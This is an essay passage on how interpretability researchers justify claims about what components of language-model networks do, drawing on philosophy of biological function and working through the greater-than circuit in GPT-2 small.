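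Linear maps can also be too permissive. Suppose a layer of an adding network holds $a+b+c$ and $a+b-c$, and the next layer reads only the first number. A linear map can recover $a+b$ as half their sum and $c$ as half their difference. If a researcher replaces $a+b$ with 9 and leaves $c$ at 3, inverting the map gives 12 and 6, and the next layer reads 12. The hypothesis that the network still has to add $c$ therefore scores 100%, although the network has already added it. Patching the second number alone would reveal the mistake, because nothing downstream reads it.

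Sutter and colleagues similarly found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. But as the largest Pythia model learned IOI, the scores of linear maps followed its performance more closely than the scores of non-linear maps did. The researchers say that this makes linear maps intuitively attractive, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

Researchers had a similar dispute earlier about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. A complicated probe can memorize the answers instead of finding them in the network. Researchers never agreed on a limit to complexity, but they did develop useful controls. For alignment maps, a natural control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If that map also scores 100%, the same score on the trained network is no evidence about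 what the network learned.

### Requiring the map to generalize

A lookup table gives no useful output for cases it doesn't list. If the designer of the adding network's map had filled in entries only for the digits 0 to 4, the map would give arbitrary totals for swaps involving a 7. So another way to exclude maps that do the computation themselves is to test them on new kinds of input.

Sutter and colleagues tried this with Pythia-410m on IOI. In their main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When they tested with names not used in training, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that can do IOI from one that can't, which the original test did not.

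But it matters how the test inputs differ from the training data. The maps that scored over 80% on small untrained networks did so on new random vectors of the same sort as those in their training data, which is a weaker test than new names. Generalization may also fail to distinguish between two algorithms for the same task. In the experiment with the two logical formulas, the non-linear maps for both algorithms did well on unseen inputs, even though each network had been built around only one of them. A researcher who wants to show that a network uses one algorithm rather than another needs a test on which the other algorithm's map fails.

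### Accepting several explanations

A third option is to give up the demand for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a pragmatic researcher might accept several, as long as each lets her predict and control the network. Those who think understanding requires a unique explanation would need stricter criteria.

Cummins's account is compatible with the pragmatic view, because Cummins defines functions relative to an analytical account of a capacity and never says that a capacity has only one such account. Two accounts can describe the same process at different levels of detail, or describe different stages of it. For example, an account of IOI that mentions only "finding the repeated name" is compatible with one that divides this step between two kinds of attention head.

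Other accounts do conflict. In the first adding network, "$u$ holds $a+b$" and "$u$ holds $b+c$" predict different outputs for the same swap, so accepting both would mean ignoring the experiment. With alignment maps the conflict is harder to see, because each account has its own map and therefore its own set of swaps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects the dispute about maps to the question of which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. If a researcher can choose different operations for every account, hardly any account will ever fail.

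When several accounts survive fair tests, a researcher can look for what they have in common. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that implement it change. The surviving accounts may also share a claim about one component. Suppose two accounts of IOI differ on how GPT-2 small finds the repeated name, but in both, head 9.9 copies whichever name it attends to. Copying that name is then a function of head 9.9 relative to either account, so a researcher can make that claim before anyone has settled how the earlier heads contribute.

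## Telling a relative function claim from an arbitrary one

People call function claims arbitrary partly because the claims are relative to an account. If copying names is a function of head 9.9 relative to some account of IOI, it may seem that a researcher with a different account could deny it and be equally right. But "arbitrary" can refer to three different complaints, and some are much more serious than others.

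### Relative, unmotivated and unstable claims

A function claim is *relative* if its truth depends on a capacity that somebody chose. This isn't a problem by itself. A train's speed depends on the reference point, but someone who chooses the ground as the reference point can't also choose the speed. Likewise, a researcher who chooses a capacity doesn't choose which parts contribute to it. Relativity causes problems only when a researcher doesn't state the capacity, because readers will then assume their own, as newspaper readers did with ENCODE.

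A claim is *unmotivated* if nothing favors the chosen capacity over countless others. For example, the claim that head 9.9 keeps GPT-2 small from writing "Tuesday" is probably true, but we have no reason to care about it, and it would be misleading to present it as *the* function of the head. A capacity can be worth choosing because somebody needs to understand it, as when users complain that a model refuses harmless requests, though that need is not evidence about how the network works. A capacity can also be worth choosing because the network seems to process the relevant inputs in the same way, for example if a circuit found on some of them works on the rest.

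The serious complaint against a function claim is that it is *unstable*, meaning that the verdict changes with the method while the capacity stays fixed. If one experiment suggests that a head helps with a capacity and another suggests that it hinders the same capacity on the same kind of input, they can't both be right. Head 0.10 seemed to hurt performance on IOI when researchers corrupted the prompts with noise, but that result was an artifact of the noise.

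A verdict can also change because the contrast changed, which changes the question being answered. Two results about why the model wrote "Mary" conflict only if both contrast "Mary" with the same alternative.

Even then, the conflict may be only apparent. Suppose two labs measure a head's effect on the same logit difference with the same kind of corrupted input. One gets an average of 0.40 from 50 prompts, and the other gets −0.10 from 50 others. If the effect has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, the gap of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.40, so chance could easily have produced it. Pooling the prompts gives 0.15, with a standard error of 0.20. The different results don't make the head's role relative to the lab, because neither lab has yet shown whether the head helps.

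### Perspectives and levels

Craver's *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), a chapter in Huneman's collection *Functions*, is the best-known defense of perspectivalism, the view that functions depend on what an investigator wants to explain but causes don't. Craver's main example is the NMDA receptor, a protein that lets calcium into a nerve cell when a chemical signal arrives while the cell is already active. Neuroscientists who study spatial memory see the receptor as part of how connections between cells strengthen, which helps the brain map its surroundings. Others use it to explain chronic pain or programmed cell death. Craver calls the activity at the top of such an explanation its "topping-off point". The investigator's interests select this activity, and the activity then determines which lower-level parts are relevant.

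Craver insists that perspectivalism has limits. Whether a system behaves in the way we want to explain, whether a given part exists and whether that part is relevant to the behavior are all empirical questions. His example is the textbook criteria for a neurotransmitter. The sending cell must make the chemical and release enough of it to affect the receiving cell, applying it artificially must have the same effect, and something must clear it away afterwards. None of the criteria concerns how cells came to have the chemical. Once an investigator has decided to study communication between nerve cells, the criteria also leave her little choice about which chemicals count as neurotransmitters.

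Perspectivalism therefore accepts that function claims are relative without making them unstable. It does less to rule out unmotivated claims, since an interest is enough to justify a topping-off point. Craver accepts this. He thinks researchers should be free to describe the functions of parts in cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and that anyone who calls an outcome good or healthy has to defend that judgment without appealing to evolution.

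*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that more depends on perspective than Craver can allow. He and many others hold that mechanisms form real hierarchies, with parts at one level making up a whole at the next. The paper argues against combining this view with perspectivalism about function.

1. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some activity.
2. The activity determines which parts count. Galen thought the heart separated clean blood from waste, so he took its central wall to be a filter. Harvey thought it was a pump, so he looked at its muscles.
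3. A level consists of parts that affect one another in producing the activity.
4. So if the activity depends on an investigator's perspective, the levels do too.

The paper adds a case from neuroscience, ephaptic coupling, in which nerve cells influence their neighbors through electric fields. This mechanism cuts across the levels of the more familiar mechanism of synaptic signaling. The paper concludes that one must either find a stronger basis for functions or accept something weaker than real hierarchies.

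The argument seems right, but it does little to weaken claims about attention heads. In an account of IOI, one researcher may treat the four S-Inhibition Heads as a single component and another as four. The two researchers describe different levels, but the weights and the results of any given patching experiment are the same for both. Craver also says in the 2013 chapter that he is a perspectivalist about mechanisms as well as functions, though according to the paper he is unclear about what follows for levels.

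Williams and colleagues take a similar view of how to divide a network into parts. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to break activations into simpler features, and the number of features depends on the settings they choose. Researchers often treat this "feature splitting" as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no true set, since the right division depends on what one wants to explain. That is a good answer when a coarse division and a fine one serve different aims. It wouldn't excuse two runs with identical settings that gave conflicting accounts of the same behavior, because the division would then be unstable.

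### Functions that depend on circumstances

Contextualists about the brain hold that a region's function changes with its circumstances. In the visual area MT, for example, the same neurons can signal how things move or how far away they are, depending partly on the input. The contextualist Daniel Burnston concludes that any account of what MT contributes has to vary with the situation. *Context and Neural Function* replies that neuroscientists want generalizations, and that these can rest on what MT is competent to do.

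Contextualism is independent of perspectivalism, though the two are easy to confuse. If MT signals depth when nothing in view is moving, it does so regardless of who is studying it. Similarly, the induction heads that continue a repeated sequence on one kind of prompt and signal a repeated name on another do so regardless of who is studying them. Their function varies with the prompt, so a function claim should specify which prompts it covers.

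Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, complains that contextualists have no satisfying account of how researchers assign functions, other than by stipulation. An experiment on mice shows why such an account is hard to give. Researchers marked cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while mice explored one setting. They later reactivated those cells while shocking the mice in a different setting. The mice froze when they were returned to the first setting, where nothing bad had happened. The researchers concluded that the cells store a memory of that setting.

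According to Mace, at least six candidate functions fit these results. The cells might store the whole memory, part of it, or only an index to a memory stored in the cortex. They might also help to keep similar memories apart, to complete a partial memory, or to modulate other regions that do the remembering. Some of these are compatible, but storing the memory and only indexing it are not. The experimenters' interest in memory doesn't determine which is correct. Later experiments can at least narrow the choice. Bernier and colleagues found that silencing the dentate gyrus during training disrupted learning, while silencing it afterwards didn't stop the mice from recalling the setting where they had been shocked.

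One way to avoid such disputes is to stop assigning functions. In *Brain regions as difference-makers*, Klein (2017) proposes that brain imaging gives evidence about which regions make a difference to a psychological process, rather than about where functions are located. Mace reads Klein as reducing functions to causal roles and objects that we still need to know what a part is for.

A cautious researcher could report only that patching head 9.9 changes the logit difference by a certain amount. That is often the right thing to report, but it is as relative as a function claim, because the amount depends on the metric, the prompts and the contrast. It also omits what the head does, which a researcher needs to know to predict the head's behavior on new prompts.

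### Whether only the nearest effect counts

Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, object to letting context decide which of a thing's effects is its function. The heart pumps, which circulates blood, which brings nutrients to cells, which keeps us alive. Many philosophers think all of these are functions of the heart, and that a heart specialist and a lung specialist can each pick the one that suits them. Fagerberg and Garson think the heart's only function is to pump, and that the later effects are benefits of pumping.

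They argue that different parts of a body are meant to do different things. If keeping us alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and the lungs, and we would lose the distinction between their jobs. Similarly, when a car won't start, every part of the engine fails to make the car go, but a mechanic looks for the part that isn't doing its own job, since replacing every part would waste her time. Finally, they add that if diseases are failures of function, a heart that beats normally behind a blocked artery shouldn't count as diseased.

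Fagerberg and Garson write about proper functions, which a part can fail to perform, and they accept that scientists also use "function" in a weaker sense, so their thesis doesn't contradict Cummins. But their first argument applies well to networks. If "helps keep the loss low" were enough to state a head's function, most heads would have the same one. Cummins's definition already separates what a part does from the capacity this helps to explain. A researcher can therefore give the nearest effect as what the head does and the more distant one as the capacity, as the copying claim about head 9.9 does.

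### A form for the claim

*Context and Neural Function* proposes a general form for claims about the brain, which names the part, what it does, the system, the context and the goal. William Wimsatt had proposed a similar form in 1972 that also named the theory behind the claim. For a network component, the form needs to include the choices an experimenter makes:

> In *model*, *component* does *activity*. This helps explain *capacity*, as scored by *metric* on *input set*, with *contrast* as the corrupted input and *substitute value* replacing whatever the experiment removes. Effects count if they exceed *threshold*. The result held when the researcher varied *variations*.

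A completed form covers one component, so it gives only part of an analytical account. An abstract doesn't need to include the full form, but a researcher who can't fill it in doesn't yet know what she has claimed.

Changing the capacity or the contrast in a function claim usually changes the question, so a different answer isn't a sign that the claim is arbitrary. Changing the sample of prompts shouldn't change the answer. Changing the replacement value may or may not change the question.

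### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) contains a good claim to try the form on. The paper uses path patching to find the components with which GPT-2 small completes Greater-Than prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17".

| Slot | What Hanna and colleagues report | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Component | MLP blocks 8 to 11 and seven attention heads | Yes |
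| Activity | The heads pass on the start year, and the later MLP blocks raise the logits of later years | Yes, but how the blocks do it is open |
| Model | GPT-2 small | Yes |
| Capacity | Predicting a valid end year, which they also call greater-than | Yes, but the second name is broader |
| Metric | Probability difference, with a second score as a check | Yes |
| Input set | One template with 120 nouns, centuries from 11 to 17 and start years from 02 to 98 | Yes |
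| Contrast | The same sentence with a start year ending in 01 | Yes |
| Replacement value | Activations from the 01 sentence | Yes |
| Threshold | Components that stood out in heat maps, with no numerical cutoff in the account of the search | No |
| Variations | Other prompts and other circuits of similar size and location | Partly |

This is a better record than most papers would have. The metric and the contrast determine what the circuit's score means, so those fields are worth a closer look.

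A model that always answered 99 would score 100% on probability difference (the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones) without comparing anything. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured the sharpness of the cutoff, $p_{s+1}-p_{s-1}$, where $s$ is the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of end year $y$. That model's sharpness would be 0 on almost every prompt. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a sharpness of 6.0%.

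They tested the circuit by giving the 01 sentence to everything outside it. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they describe as 89.5% of the original (89.0% using the rounded figures). The circuit did slightly worse than the whole model on this score but better on sharpness, which rose to 8%. When they gave the 01 sentence to the circuit and the normal sentence to the rest of the model, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

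Some arithmetic helps to interpret that last figure. Suppose a model ignored the start year and spread its probability evenly over the end years 02 to 99. Its probability difference would be

$$\frac{100-2s}{98}$$

This is 82% for a start year of 10, −82% for a start year of 90, and 0 on average. The score of −36.6% is well below 0, so the patched circuit evidently did more than withhold the start year. It pushed the model towards early years, as would be expected if the model used 1701 as the war's start year. As with the swapped names on IOI, the drop may therefore be larger than if the model only lacked the circuit's information.

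The same arithmetic shows that the contrast is weak for early start years, since a model that made no use of the start year would score as well on a start year of 10 as GPT-2 small does on average. Separate scores for ranges of start years would be more informative than one average. The figure of 89% also depends on treating a score of 0 as total failure. With −36.6% as the floor, the circuit recovers 109.3 of 118.3 points, or 92%.

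The year 01 is also a slightly odd choice because, as Hanna and colleagues note in an appendix, the heads attend rather little to the start year when it is 01. The patch therefore changes where the heads attend as well as what they pass on. Corrupting only the signals that determine attention lowered the circuit's performance by 15%.

### What the greater-than evidence supports

The evidence supports a narrow restatement of the function claim well. In GPT-2 small, MLP 10 raises the logits of years after the start year, which helps the model favor valid end years on "lasted from" prompts rather than answer as if the start year were 01. Patching MLP 10's direct route to the output lowered performance by 56%, and patching its routes through later components lowered it by 16%. For MLP 8, patching the direct route lowered performance by only 14%, but patching its effect on the other MLP blocks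 lowered it by 39%, so it would be wrong to credit all four blocks with the same activity.

The claim also extends to some other prompts. The circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" (where YY is the last two digits of the start year), and 88.9% on price ranges. It recovered only 67.8% on a list of rising years. This increased to 90.3% when Hanna and colleagues added MLP 7 and two more heads.

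Other prompts suggest that "greater-than" is the wrong name for the capacity. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model should choose an earlier year, but it chooses a later one, using the same circuit. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. In short sequences of random years, it also tends to choose a later year. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where comparing numbers would help, it repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the circuit lies somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability.

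A better statement of the capacity would be that GPT-2 small tends to continue certain kinds of text with a larger number, whether or not a larger number is right. This covers both the successes and the mistakes, and it predicts that the circuit will be active in both. It also answers the objection that the choice of capacity is arbitrary, because the capacity is now defined by what the model does instead of what the task's designers had in mind.

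Several other restatements would need new experiments.

- *These components make the model write a year at all.* The 01 sentence also calls for a year, so testing this would require a contrast that doesn't.
- *The result doesn't depend on the year 01.* Testing this would require other start years as the contrast, such as 1763 for 1741, and a constant replacement value that does as little damage as possible.
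- *This is the only mechanism for the task.* The reverse test shows that corrupting the circuit ruins performance, but finding alternatives would take a search designed for that purpose.
- *The MLP blocks work by reading the start year's place in an ordered representation.* The model's internal codes for years do have such an order. But removing the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output only lowered the probability difference to 64.7%, so something else may be carrying much of it.

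A function claim can be true of an MLP block without being true of any of its neurons. No single neuron in MLP 10 computes greater-than. The ten most important of its 3,072 neurons together compute it imperfectly when Hanna and colleagues add up their effects.

### Signs that a claim has outrun its capacity

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head in a chat model, and the model's refusal rate on 500 harmful requests in English drops from 90% to 40%. She writes that the head contributes to refusals on this prompt set, which is what she found. In the introduction, this becomes "the head helps the model refuse harmful requests". In the abstract, it becomes "the head detects harm", and in the press release, "the head is for safety".

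The version in the introduction leaves out the prompt set and implies that the head's effect depends on whether a request is harmful. If ablating the head also cut refusals of harmless requests from 30% to 5%, it would seem to help the model refuse in general. "Detects harm" attributes an activity to the head that refusal counts can't establish. "Is for safety" also covers everything else people want from a safe model, and suggests that somebody or something put the head there for that purpose.

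Names of this sort are easy to spot because they refer to the containing capacity by an abstract noun, such as "safety", "honesty" or "reasoning", that no single metric could score. The sentence also lacks a "rather than" clause to state a contrast. Often the name also assigns the function of the whole to the part, which Fagerberg and Garson call a fallacy of division. Craver similarly objects to calling dopamine a happiness neurotransmitter, because dopamine does many other things in the brain and the label alludes to higher-level mechanisms that the speaker may know almost nothing about.

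It also helps to ask what result would count against the claim. The claim that the head contributes to refusals of harmful requests in English would be weakened if ablating the head made no difference on a fresh set of such requests. Someone who claims that the head "is for safety" can always reply to such a result that the head must help with some other part of safety.
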